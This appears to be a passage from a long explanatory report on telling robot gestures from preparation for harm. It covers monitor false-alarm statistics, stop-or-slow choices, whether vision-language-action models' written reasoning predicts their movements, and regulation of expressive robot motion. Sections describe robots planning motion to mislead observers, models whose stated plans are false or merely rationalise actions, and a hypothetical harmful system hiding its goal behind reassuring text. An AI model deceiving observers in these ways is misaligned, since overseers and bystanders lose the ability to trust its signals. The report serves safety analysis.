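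With n runs, the lowest false-alarm rate this argument can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a rate of one in 100,000 would take 99,999 successful runs, or about 69 days of nonstop operation at one minute per run.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have recorded. An unlucky set could contain only low scores and make the threshold too low. The probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9 to the power of 19, or about 14%.

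The guarantee holds only for runs like the recorded ones. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) warn that thresholds can become unreliable when the robot meets clutter, different lighting or a reworded instruction. They added runs with these conditions to the training and calibration data. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. For one model on a real arm, the added runs raised the average F1 from 0.41 to 0.54.

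That is an improvement, but a rule that flagged every run scored 0.73, only because about 58% of the runs failed. In a test with that many failures, more than 99% of the alarms from the monitor at the start of this section would be real. Such tests can show whether one detector is better than another, but not what share of its alarms would be real when harm is rare.

### Waiting for more evidence

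A monitor can also wait for a second sign of danger before raising an alarm. If two checks were independent, and each flagged 99% of dangerous movements and 1% of harmless ones, both would flag only one harmless movement in 10,000. About 9% of the movements flagged by both would be dangerous, and with three such checks about 91% would be.

But checks on the same movement are rarely independent. A dancing robot that triggers an alarm with one wide swing will probably trigger it again with the next. If half of the harmless movements that set off the first check also set off the second, the share of alarms that are real only doubles, to about 0.2%. The second check should therefore measure something different from the first.

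Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a detector on this principle. It uses two scores, one for how unfamiliar the camera images are and one for how uncertain the robot's model is about what to do next. The detector adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. An unfamiliar kitchen therefore shouldn't set it off if the model's uncertainty is low, and neither should a brief rise in uncertainty. Römer and colleagues don't multiply the two false-alarm rates, because the scores aren't independent.

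Waiting before stopping a robot gives it time to recover by itself, as some robots did in *FailureSpot* (2026), a study of failure detection, but it also leaves less time to stop. If a monitor checks every tenth of a second and needs three alarms in a row, it reacts 0.2 seconds later than if it needed only one. A hand moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres in that time. But *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that a very early warning is more likely to be false, because the danger may disappear in the meantime.

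### Slowing down, backing away or asking a person

A robot has options besides carrying on and stopping completely, such as slowing down. The table compares four responses to an alarm, using the same illustrative costs as before and assuming that slowing down prevents half of the harm.

| Response | Cost if needless | Harm prevented | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | None | 9.9 |
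| Slow down | 0.1 | Half | 5.0 |
| Controlled stop | 1 | All | 1.0 |
| Cut the power, with a risk of falling | 11 | All | 11.0 |

A controlled stop is the best choice if the robot can make one. If it can stop only by cutting its power, slowing down is better than either stopping or carrying on. Slowing also makes sense on much weaker evidence, because it is better than carrying on when the probability of harm exceeds about one in 50,000, while a controlled stop is better than slowing only above about one in 5,600.

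Backing away can keep the robot upright and give the person more room, but the robot needs to check that nobody is behind it. It may also have to keep hold of whatever it is carrying.

Asking a person has little downside if the robot can wait for the answer. Liu and colleagues' survey includes a method that uses a model's uncertainty to decide when a person should intervene. This could suit a robot that hasn't yet picked up a knife, but not one whose arm is already swinging, because a fast hand can cross a table in under a second and the reviewers in Baltimore County took up to two minutes.

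One robot making 1,000 movements a day would ask about ten needless questions, which an employee could probably manage. A hundred such robots would ask roughly 1,000 questions a day, of which one would concern a real danger. A remote operator answering all of them in an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each.

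## Evidence of purpose beyond the movement itself

Suppose two robots raise an arm along the same path at the same speed, one to wave and the other to hit the visitor in front of it. Until the paths diverge, what the visitor sees is equally probable in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior odds don't change. If one raised arm in 1,000 is the start of a blow, the visitor should still put the risk at one in 1,000 when the hand is above the robot's head.

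A monitor with perfect sensors would do no better if it measured only the movement. Real paths are rarely identical, and a robot about to strike might brace its legs first. But the more alike the two movements are, the closer the ratio stays to 1.

### The time left once the paths diverge

If the hand is 60 centimetres from the visitor's face when the striking arm turns towards it, and moves at 1.5 metres per second, it will reach the face in 0.4 seconds. A robot that takes 0.1 seconds to react to an alarm and 0.3 seconds to stop will move its hand another 37.5 centimetres after the alarm. The monitor therefore has 0.15 seconds, or 22.5 centimetres of hand movement, to recognise the blow. If the paths diverge less than 37.5 centimetres from the face, even instant recognition comes too late to prevent contact, though it could soften the impact.

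The visitor isn't much better placed. Someone who needs a quarter of a second to react has 0.15 seconds left to duck.

Evidence that is available before the arm goes up gives people more time, and it can differ between the two robots while their movements are still the same.

### Commands, objects and people within reach

With a preprogrammed robot, the best evidence of purpose is usually the command. If the log shows that an operator started the "wave" routine, the rest of the path is already known. The log can still be wrong if somebody has mislabelled the routine or altered the record. It also doesn't show who is in the way, and the children at the martial-arts shows were apparently hurt by routines that ran as programmed.

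A command is weaker evidence of purpose when a vision-language-action model turns it into movement, because the model may carry it out badly. The code-writing Gemini 4 models that Kadam and Parsa mention might be easier to check. Someone could read the code before it runs, and the code determines the movement, at least until it calls another routine or responds to camera input.

An object in the robot's hand is stronger evidence of harmful purpose in some settings than in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot holds a knife in 60% of attacks. If kitchen robots hold knives in 30% of their harmless movements, the likelihood ratio is only 2. In a hotel lobby, where robots might hold knives in 0.1% of their harmless movements, the ratio would be 600. An empty hand is only mildly reassuring in either place, since a robot can hit someone without a knife.

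Where people are standing can rule out an imminent blow more reliably than it can predict one. A robot can wave at someone across the room but can't hit them from there, so no blow is about to land if nobody is within reach. That changes if somebody walks up or the robot steps forward. Having somebody within reach is weak evidence of an attack, as in the serving counter example, but it can still be a reason to stop. According to Parada, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close.

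### Announcements

A robot could say "I'm going to wave from here" before it raises its arm, but a robot that is about to strike could just as easily say the same. If robots that are about to wave and robots that are about to strike make this announcement equally often, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't reassure anyone.

An announcement can still make later evidence stronger. In the invented example from the start, a fast swing towards a person followed in 80% of harmful cases and 4% of harmless ones. A harmless robot that has just announced that it will wave from where it stands should hardly ever swing at someone. If it does so in only 0.1% of cases, the likelihood ratio rises from 20 to 800, and the same swing raises the probability of harm to about 44% instead of 2%. A specific announcement is more useful than a merely friendly one because people can notice when the robot departs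 from it.

If the announcement is false, a visitor who believes it may relax too early and step closer, leaving less time to react.

### Reasoning that robots write before acting

Some vision-language-action models write a short description of what they will do before they output a movement. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the model writes that its next step is to pick up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, then adds "left arm moves forward". Google DeepMind argued that people who read these texts can predict the robot's next steps, which makes the robot safer and easier to trust. It called its evidence for this qualitative.

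If the claim is right, written reasoning could distinguish the two robots with raised arms, since only one would write "wave to the visitor".

Gemini Robotics 1.5 also divides the work between a model that plans the task and one that moves the robot, and both can write out their reasoning. The July 2026 successor keeps this division. Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planning model hands physical execution to a separate vision-language-action model. Parada doesn't specify whether that second model still writes out its reasoning. If it doesn't, people can read that the robot plans to greet a guest, but not how it will move its arm.

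### Whether the movement matches the text

Two tests from October 2026 compared what models wrote with what they did next. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) checked whether driving models that wrote about going left or right planned a path that ended on that side. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked whether a simulated robot arm closed its gripper after its model, DeepThinkVLA, wrote that it would grasp something, and opened it after the model wrote that it would let go.

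| Model | Stated intention | How often the movement matched |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Left or right | 187 of 202 scenes (93%) |
| AutoVLA, other scenes | Left or right | 66 of 74 scenes (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Left or right | 59 of 121 scenes (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Left or right | 71 of 155 scenes (46%) |
| DeepThinkVLA | Grasp or release | 9% (opposite movement 15%, no detectable movement 76%) |

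If a model makes the same number of mistakes in each direction, these figures convert into likelihood ratios. When AutoVLA writes "left", the ratio in favour of a left-hand path is 187/15, or about 12. For Alpamayo-1.5 it is 71/84, or about 0.85, so its text is almost useless as a guide to direction.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the Alpamayo models. Their example texts include many small nudges around obstacles, while AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about 7 metres apart. The test used only the path's endpoint, so a car that nudged left and then returned to its lane could count as a mismatch.

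Many of DeepThinkVLA's missing movements may also have a harmless explanation, because each text covers only ten actions and the arm may still have been on its way to the object. Movements opposite to the text are harder to explain. When the model wrote that it would let go, the gripper closed on 24% of occasions and opened on 9%, so somebody who put a hand under the object to catch it would usually not have received it.

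### Text that predicts a movement without causing it

AutoVLA's text predicted the car's path well, but the decision it stated had little effect on that path. When Manalu and colleagues replaced the decision with one from a different scene, the path in the first set of scenes moved only about a centimetre more than it did after a harmless rewording. Deleting the text moved it 45 centimetres more than the rewording did, so the model apparently needed some text.

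Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, found the same weakness in numerical plans. In their baseline system, one part of the model chose target positions for a robot arm and another part produced the movement. Erasing a target changed the movement only 0.6% as much as rerunning the model with different random noise did. After they redesigned the connection between the two parts, erasing the targets lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points, so the arm's success now depended partly on the plan.

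A forecast can be useful to a bystander whether or not it causes the robot's movement, but one that only happens to match the movement can fail when circumstances change. Researchers have measured this match in ordinary tasks, not attacks. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They point out that a text can agree with the action at every step and still rationalise a decision the model reached in some other way.

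Text does steer some models. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that giving DeepThinkVLA instructions that named the wrong object lowered its success rate by about 86 percentage points. Supplying the reasoning it would have written under the correct instruction restored 47.8 of those points.

This is the same model whose gripper often did the opposite of what the model had written. When Karnik and colleagues replaced its reasoning with gibberish, they detected no drop in success (90%, against 86% with the original text). The most likely explanation is that the robot's instructions in this test were correct, so the model could do without the reasoning, whereas in the other experiment the reasoning was the only input that still named the right object. Text may therefore be better evidence of which object this robot is going for than of what its hand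 will do there, which matters more to someone worried about being hit.

*CoTinyVLA* (2026) reports another apparent case of steering. Replacing a small model's plan with a contradictory one cut its success rate from 100% to 55%, while an empty plan cut it to 60%, a difference of two runs out of 40. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from losing the correct plan, and there is little sign that the robot followed the contradictory one.

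Results can also differ within one model. Alpamayo-1.5's text was useless as a guide to left and right, but Karnik and colleagues found that correcting its reasoning made it drive more safely, cutting collisions in the 300 hardest scenes from 15.3% to 10.7%. The corrected model wrote about braking more than twice as often, and its total slowing after those statements rose from 8.4 to 24 metres per second. If that total covers all 6,066 statements, the average is about 0.004 metres per second, so the fall in collisions is better evidence that the text mattered.

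### Checking the movement against the plan

A robot could compare its movement with its written plan before it moves. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, describe a model that correctly planned to pick up a can of soup but then grasped the cream cheese. Their method has the model propose up to ten movements, simulates the outcome of each, and uses a separate vision-language model to look for one that fulfils the plan. This raised success by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar tasks, and took about a third of a second with ten candidates.

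The check could miss a blow. To save time, the second model gets only the picture from the start of the task and the predicted picture from the end of the movement. If the arm hit somebody on its way to the basket and the soup still ended up inside, those two pictures could look fine. Outside a simulator, the robot would also need a good way to predict the effects of its movements.

Correcting the reasoning itself is slower. The method Karnik and colleagues used took about 2.3 seconds per step for the car and 4.4 seconds for the arm, so it could help before a movement starts but not in the middle of a swing. Speed can also make the text less informative. *Fast ECoT* (2025) found that reasoning was generally less faithful to the action when the model produced the two asynchronously, probably because the text lagged behind.

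### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule lets an observer combine clues by multiplying their likelihood ratios. After an alarm from the illustrative monitor in the last section, the odds of harm were about 1 to 1,000. The operator might then see that the robot is holding a knife, which in this example happens in 50% of preparations for harm and 1% of harmless movements. The knife's likelihood ratio is 50, so the odds rise to 50 to 1,000, a probability of about 5%.

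This is correct only if the two clues are independent, which here means that the alarm doesn't make a knife any more or less likely, both among harmful movements and among harmless ones. The full rule is

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H, E_1)}$$

E₁ is the alarm and E₂ is the knife. The last fraction depends on how common knives are among movements that have already set off the alarm. If the monitor reacts to knives, then knives will also be common among its false alarms.

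| Harmless alarms that involve a knife | Likelihood ratio of the knife after an alarm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 50 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, the operator has learned nothing from the knife, because the alarm had already taken it into account.

A robot's text and its movement are also likely to contain the same errors, because the model bases both on the same camera images. If it mistakes someone's hand for a cup, it may write "pick up the cup" and then crush the hand. Similarly, an announcement that the robot generates from its written plan shouldn't count as separate evidence for that plan.

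Reassuring evidence works the same way, with a ratio below 1. Suppose the clues really are independent and the operator finds a log entry for a wave, and such an entry is 100 times less common before a blow than before a harmless movement. The odds of a blow fall from 50 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That is still above the last section's threshold of about 1 in 10,000, so the operator should still stop the robot if a controlled stop is possible.

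### Signals that are costly to fake

Signalling theory, which economists and biologists both use, explains why some signals deserve more trust than others. Suppose a sender gains B if others believe it is harmless. The signal costs a harmless sender C₁ and a harmful sender C₂. It separates the two when

$$C_1 < B < C_2$$

because only the harmless sender then has a reason to send it. A robot needn't feel these costs. They can fall on the operator's plans or on whatever objective the robot's software pursues.

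A friendly wave is weak evidence that a robot is harmless, because it takes almost no effort whether or not the robot is about to strike. Stepping back is better evidence, because a robot about to strike would lose its chance until it came forward again. A robot that was only going to wave would lose a few seconds and could greet the visitor just as well from further away. If, to use invented numbers, 90% of harmless robots would step back when asked and only 10% of those about to strike would, seeing a robot step back divides the odds that it is about to strike by nine.

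Stepping back also makes a blow differ from a wave sooner. If the visitor is a metre beyond the robot's reach and the robot walks at one metre per second, it has to walk for a second before it can strike, which it doesn't need to do before waving. This gives the visitor more time even if the robot stepped back to mislead them.

Opening an empty gripper shows that the robot isn't holding a weapon or gripping anything else at that moment. This is more informative than a nod, but the robot can still quickly close the gripper again or hit someone with it open.

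Cutting motor torque removes more of the danger. Ignoring gravity and friction, the energy a joint can put into a swing is its torque times the angle it turns in radians. A shoulder that applies 40 newton-metres over one radian delivers up to 40 joules. With a limit of 4 newton-metres, it delivers up to 4 joules, and the hand arrives at about a third of the speed.

An observer needs some way to know that the torque is low. A green light that the robot's software can switch on is no better evidence than an announcement. A limp arm is more convincing, and so is a power switch that somebody has to reset by hand, because the robot can't quickly restore power itself. A humanoid should limit torque only in its arms, since it needs its legs to stay upright.

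### Movement planned to mislead

A robot that uses a model of the observer to calculate which movement makes its goal clearest can use the same model to hide that goal. Dragan showed this in her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), by reversing legibility so that the robot's movement made the wrong goal look more probable.

In an online test with 313 people, a dot moved towards one of two targets in one of three misleading ways. One path kept both targets about equally probable until the end, much like the two raised arms, and people guessed its target about as well as chance. A path that suggested the wrong target throughout misled them even more. In that case the likelihood ratio favours the wrong target, so an observer who trusts the movement does worse than one who ignores it.

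Dragan also had a robot arm play a game with 12 people, who had to guess which of two bottles it would grab and take it before the arm did. After two honest practice rounds, the arm made a misleading movement. Seven people thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three attributed it to mechanical necessity, such as the arm having to stretch out. Trust in the robot fell, but a harmless game with 12 players is weak evidence of how people would respond to a robot that could hurt them.

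A robot's written account can be false even if no one trained or instructed it to deceive. Before any correction, 31% of DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding something were wrong, as judged by another AI model. In one case it reported holding a moka pot when its gripper was empty. If a system did pursue a harmful goal and benefited from hiding it, it could produce a reassuring sentence as easily as a friendly wave.

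## Whether to restrict expressive use of hardware that can injure

A restaurant that wants its robot to greet guests could have it wave a strong arm or show "Hello" on a screen, and the screen can't hit anyone. This suggests an argument for restriction:

- Some actuators can injure people.
- Neither bystanders nor monitors can reliably tell a gesture made with such an actuator from preparation for harm in time to act.
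- Lights, sounds, screens or paths projected onto the floor can carry the message instead.
- Robots should therefore not signal with those actuators.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, which is that a message isn't worth a risk that another way of sending it would avoid. That is plausible if the other way works just as well. If it doesn't, somebody has to weigh the loss against the risk. Let B_m be the value of sending the message by movement, B_a the value of sending it by the best alternative, p the probability that the gesture injures someone, and L the cost of the injury. The gesture is worth making only if

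$$B_m - B_a > pL$$

Suppose a guest values a high-five at $1 more than a greeting on a screen, and one high-five in 100,000 causes an injury that costs $20,000. The risk costs 20 cents, so the high-five is worth it. A kick at a show might be worth $20 more to the audience than a film of the same kick. But if children are standing close and one kick in 500 hits somebody, the risk costs $40. (All of these figures are invented.)

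The organiser of a show gets most of the benefit while a child in the front row bears the risk, which is a reason to have rules rather than leave the decision to organisers. Insurance could in principle make organisers pay for the risk, but a lawyer told 胡 that insurers have almost no past claims to base premiums on.

### Which actuators are strong enough

The argument for the ban is much more convincing for a kicking leg than for a nodding head, though one could object that almost any moving part can hurt somebody, so the ban would cover both. A head with an effective mass of 1 kilogram that nods at 0.2 metres per second has 0.02 joules of kinetic energy. A leg with an effective mass of 5 kilograms that kicks at 4 metres per second has 40 joules, or 2,000 times as much.

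Restaurants can also use robots without arms. Boran, in *The robot didn't go rogue*, contrasts the dancing robot in Cupertino with the wheeled robots that bring dishes to tables in Dublin, which have a cat's face and sing a tune but have "no swinging arms". One of them could still run into somebody's ankles, but that risk comes only from the wheels it needs for its job.

### What a ban would do for observers

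None of the experiments shows that people or monitors can tell a greeting from a blow in time. But functional movements are also ambiguous. A robot that reaches past a guest for a plate may alarm the guest as much as one that waves. A defender of the ban can reply that the reach gets the plate, whereas a screen could do everything the wave does.

The ban would also make a fast swing towards a person stronger evidence of danger. Take 100,000 raised arms with the rates from the first example of Bayes' rule. A hundred of them are preparation for harm, and 80 of those lead to a fast swing towards a person. Another 3,996 fast swings follow harmless raised arms, so only about 2% of fast swings are dangerous. If nine in ten of the harmless swings are gestures and the ban removes them, about 400 harmless swings remain, and the share of dangerous swings rises to about 17%.

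The 80 dangerous swings would still happen, though. The ban would prevent accidents like the kicks at martial-arts shows and make alarms more credible, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using a robot to hit somebody.

A ban would also be hard to enforce, because somebody would have to decide which movements are expressive, and observers and monitors are bad at judging a movement's purpose. A developer can label a preprogrammed wave, but not always a nod that a vision-language-action model has copied from its training data. If a robot bends its reach slightly to show which cup it is going for, the movement is both expressive and functional. A strict ban would forbid the bend and make the reach harder to interpret.

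### Lights, words and projected paths

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that other channels can replace movement. In Cohen and colleagues' test with the robot dog Spot, people predicted the robot's next action correctly more often from lights, speech or text than from body movement. That test used short clips and a list of answers, so it doesn't show what people would notice while busy with something else.

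In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper report what Amazon warehouse workers wanted from robots that move carts around them. In one study, 16 people followed a robot and then approached it from the front while it used strips of light as turn signals. Some found the lights the best guide to where it was going, but others didn't realise they worked like a car's. Apart from the lights, which the researchers kept asking about, participants commented on the robot's motion twice as often as on safety and four times as often as on any other feature.

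They also drew unsupported conclusions from the robot's motion. When the robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, one participant concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, despite having no information about whether its sensors could detect people.

In another study, 20 people acted out encounters between workers and robots. Those playing robots pretended to flash a blinker or waved towards the side on which they meant to pass, rather than turning early to make their route obvious, as a legible robot would. So the workers cared most about how the robots moved, but when they wanted to know where a robot was going, they mostly asked for lights.

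The groups did want a few signals from the robot's movement. Most asked for it to stop briefly when it detected a person, and some suggested that it turn its body to "look both ways" before entering an intersection.

These studies were small, and a single researcher sorted the comments. None compared lights with legible movement in the same task. Fraune and Knepper also warn that people may dislike what they asked for once they experience it.

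Some workers wanted a light shining in front of the robot to show its immediate direction. A projector could outline the area an arm was about to sweep. Unlike a nod, the outline would show people where not to stand, but bright sunlight could wash it out, and a crowd or a table could block it.

Each alternative also fails for some people. A guest facing away won't see a light, a noisy dining room can drown out a voice, and text is useless to people who can't read the language. A robot that pairs a light with a spoken message avoids some of these failures, and neither signal needs a strong arm.

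The argument fails when the movement is itself the message. A light can't replace a handshake, and a film of a dance is a poor substitute if people came to see the robot dance. A robot that uses sign language needs its hands, and captions may not help a deaf person whose first language is a sign language. For these uses, the gap between B_m and B_a can be large.

A screen is usually better than movement for explaining what a robot will do next. But some movements, such as a step out of reach, give people more reason to believe it, because they are harder to fake than lights or words.

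### Rocking wings and edging cars

Pilots and drivers routinely signal with controls that could kill someone. Under the international rules of the air, a military pilot who intercepts a civil aircraft flies slightly above it, ahead of it and normally to its left, then rocks the wings and flashes the navigation lights. This means "You have been intercepted. Follow me." The other pilot rocks the wings in reply and follows. If the interceptor makes an abrupt climbing turn away, the civil aircraft may proceed. An interceptor can also lower its landing gear while flying over a runway to tell the other pilot to land there.

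These signals work because they have fixed meanings that pilots learn in training. The aircraft also stay far enough apart that a rocking wing doesn't hit anything. The other pilot replies to show that they have understood, and the lights and radio are other ways to send the message. The interceptor's position is also reassuring, because a fighter can't easily shoot at an aircraft behind it, although a second fighter may be waiting further back.

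Aviation doesn't allow every dangerous part of an aircraft to be used for signaling, though. International guidance on interceptions describes firing tracer bullets to attract attention as hazardous. In 1983, a Soviet pilot fired bursts from his cannon before shooting down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 with missiles, killing all 269 people aboard. He later said that he had no tracer rounds, and the airliner's crew apparently never noticed the bursts. Signaling with a gun adds an unnecessary danger, whereas signaling with the wings uses a movement that the aircraft already needs for turning.

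Under the same guidance, interceptors should avoid startling people on civil aircraft, who may see a fighter's normal manoeuvres as dangerous. The passengers haven't learned the signals, so they are in much the same position as diners watching a robot raise its arm.

A car edging forward at a crossing has a less fixed meaning. To another driver it usually means "I'm going next", but to a pedestrian it may mean "Get out of my way". Drivers can understand it without learning a code because the car has already started to go.

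The New York Times reported in 2015 that one of Google's self-driving cars got stuck at a four-way stop during a 2009 test. It kept waiting for the other cars to stop completely, while their drivers kept inching forward. Google later programmed its cars to inch forward too.

A 1,500-kilogram car edging forward at 0.5 metres per second has about 188 joules of kinetic energy, nearly five times as much as the kick in the earlier example. But if the driver reacts within a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car travels only about half a metre before it stops. The signal is fairly safe if the nearest person is 3 metres away, but dangerous if somebody is standing against the bumper.

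A robot in a restaurant usually has none of these advantages. Guests have no training, robots have no agreed gestures, and people may sit within arm's length. Although the examples show that powerful hardware can be used to communicate safely under the right conditions, they don't establish that a humanoid should wave beside a table.

### Robots that show nothing

The argument against restriction is that a robot that gives no sign of its intentions is harder to anticipate and so more likely to collide with people. When Spot gave no signal, participants' predictions of its next action were about as accurate as guessing. Removing signals also doesn't make a robot neutral, since people who watched the plain version of the lamp built by Hu and colleagues still saw struggle and staring in it.

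This is a strong argument that robots should communicate, but it doesn't establish that they should do so with an arm that can break somebody's nose. A defender of the ban can accept the whole argument and propose that the robot signal with a light instead.

Banning the signals a robot makes by moving less is much harder to defend. A robot can pause before it reaches towards someone's face, slow down when it detects a child, lower its arms or step back. All of these can act as signals, and most use the same strong motors as a punch. But they usually reduce the chance or severity of an injury, so they would be worth making even if a screen could convey the message equally well. A ban should exempt them, as long as the robot checks that it isn't stepping back into somebody and can slow down without falling.

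### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is more relevant to this dispute than the other rules discussed here, and it tends to favour communication. One of the health and safety requirements for manufacturers in Annex III concerns machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately, for example with speech, a gesture or a movement of its body. They must also make sure that it informs operators of its next actions and the reasons for them.

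The regulation mentions body movement only as an example, so a manufacturer could presumably comply with speech and a screen. It does not ban or require waving.

The duty to communicate planned actions also leaves out most bystanders, because it is owed only to operators, the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. That definition includes an employee who starts a robot's dance but not a diner who has to dodge its hands.

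It is also unclear which robots have self-evolving behaviour. A robot that keeps learning after its sale clearly does, and a preprogrammed dancer almost certainly doesn't. A robot whose vision-language-action model stays the same after its sale is harder to classify, since it generates new movements without changing its own rules.

Annex III also requires manufacturers to eliminate the psychological stress that operators face or reduce it to the minimum possible. Under a separate requirement on moving parts, they must take account of the stress that interaction with a machine may cause, including where people and machines only share a space. That requirement doesn't mention operators, so it could protect diners. A robot that frightened people without endangering them might therefore fail to comply with the regulation.

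Other parts of the annex support the case for restrictions. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about any remaining risks. Making an arm weaker therefore comes before explaining what its movements mean.

The control system of a self-evolving machine must also not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". An inspector can check whether an arm has left that space without having to determine why. But much depends on how the manufacturer defines the space. If it is a circle around the robot, it moves with the robot, and can include a table once somebody moves the robot next to one.

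Some of these requirements may not apply to shows. Exhibitors at trade fairs and demonstrations may display machines that don't comply if a visible sign makes this clear and they take adequate measures to protect people. The regulation also excludes equipment specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks. A general-purpose humanoid that dances in a park probably isn't excluded, though its owner might argue that it is.

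The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Shops may keep selling machines that manufacturers put on the market under the old directive before then. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has to write them into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, the amendment does not change the regulation's starting date.

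### Limits on energy and speed

A limit on a robot's energy or speed applies to a wave and a punch alike, so nobody has to judge the purpose of the movement. The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, works this way, but it doesn't cover robot waiters or entertainers.

The engineer Zhou Di proposed to 胡 that performing humanoids should have compulsory limits on torque and range of movement, and that operators should keep an emergency stop within reach and train to use it.

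Such limits hardly affect a nod or a gentle wave, but they severely restrict movements whose appeal is their power. To do a backflip, a 35-kilogram humanoid may have to raise its centre of mass by half a metre, which takes about 170 joules. Leg motors that can deliver this energy in a single push can also deliver a dangerous kick, so a limit that made the kick harmless would also rule out the backflip.

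Limiting only the arms would let a humanoid keep its balance but would not prevent kicks. ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for industrial robots that must balance actively, was still a working draft in 2025. Until such a standard is final, manufacturers have no agreed test of how a humanoid should stop near people.

Beijing Daily's *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry published a draft guide to humanoid standards for comment shortly before mid-October 2026. The draft sets a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, in areas that include testing and safety. It is a plan for writing standards, so it doesn't yet limit how hard a robot may kick.

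### Limits on place

A robot can perform a violent dance safely if nobody can get near it. On 20 August 2026, the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a district with more than 300 robotics and smart-manufacturing companies, began a trial of permits for commercial robot shows. According to Beijing Youth Daily's *北京经开区在新业态审批监管领域再次迈出开创性步伐* (2026), the permits let companies operate within a limited scope and period while officials watch for risks. They are not formal licences, but formal approval may follow if the trial works.

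Three companies received permits. Xinhua's *全国首个具身机器人演出“沙盒审批”试点落地北京经开区* (2026) lists seven robots, 14 safety officers and 16 remote cameras. Officials can monitor each robot's location and operating data, along with video from the venue, and the system automatically warns them of anything abnormal.

Electronic fences at fixed venues are supposed to keep the robots inside the performance area, according to The Beijing News' *全国首个，具身机器人演出“试错空间”落地北京经开区* (2026). By November, companies also had to report every show in advance and submit its plan and content for review, according to People's Daily's *北京经开区创新举措助力机器人表演规范化* (2026).

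An electronic fence works by measuring where the robot is, so nobody has to interpret the robot's intentions. But it only confines the robot and doesn't keep children out, and in Linyi a boy crossed the line. Zhou's proposal addresses this by requiring hard barriers and a safe viewing distance for high-impact movements such as kicks and arm swings.

The boundary also has to allow for falls. If a humanoid 1.3 metres tall topples forward at the edge of its area, its head can land about 1.3 metres outside, and its outstretched arms can reach further. An electronic fence that stopped the robot by cutting its power could cause such a fall.

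Beijing Daily describes two incidents that suggest how much a physical barrier matters. In a Beijing shopping centre, a customer who didn't know the controls made a robot dog leap forward unexpectedly. Children pressed against the fence jumped back in fright, but nobody got hurt. In a Hunan shopping centre with no hard barrier, a dancing robot walked towards the audience and fell. A mother shielded her four-year-old daughter, and the robot cut her nose. The robots and their movements differed, so the comparison isn't proof, but a solid fence would probably have prevented the injury.

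The same newspaper found that some venues had fixed fences, others had only warning tape, and a few relied on staff to tell people to keep back.

Restrictions on place leave the dance intact but prevent physical contact. A guest behind a barrier can't shake the robot's hand or give it a high-five. A small restaurant may not have room for a barrier.

Supervision also costs money. The Beijing trial began with two registered safety officers per robot. One rental platform counted nearly 1,000 robots in its shows across China during the first week of October, and at that ratio they would have needed nearly 2,000 officers. If each officer earned 300 yuan a day (an invented figure), two would add 600 yuan a day to a rental that costs between several hundred and several thousand yuan a day.

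Organisers could probably afford that at the larger shows. The platform said its nearly 200 shows that week had generated more than 10 million yuan of spending nearby, or roughly 50,000 yuan per show. It has an interest in reporting a high figure, and visitors might have spent some of the money anyway.

### Limits on meaning

A legislature can also forbid threats without restricting most gestures. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, the main provisions of a state bill, as first filed, would ban the sale and use of robots with mounted weapons, the use of robots to threaten or harass people, and the use of robots to physically restrain them.

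These provisions require different kinds of judgement. An inspector can see whether a robot carries a weapon, and a witness can report that it held somebody down, but deciding whether somebody used the robot to threaten a person requires interpreting its movement. The provision on threats would apply even if a security robot's threat to a trespasser was only a bluff.

A court can judge purpose more easily than a monitor can, because it has more time. It can spend months examining the operator's messages, the robot's logs and the testimony of the person who felt threatened, while a monitor may have a fraction of a second before a blow lands. But a court would act too late to stop an arm that was already swinging, so the law would work mainly through deterrence and punishment.

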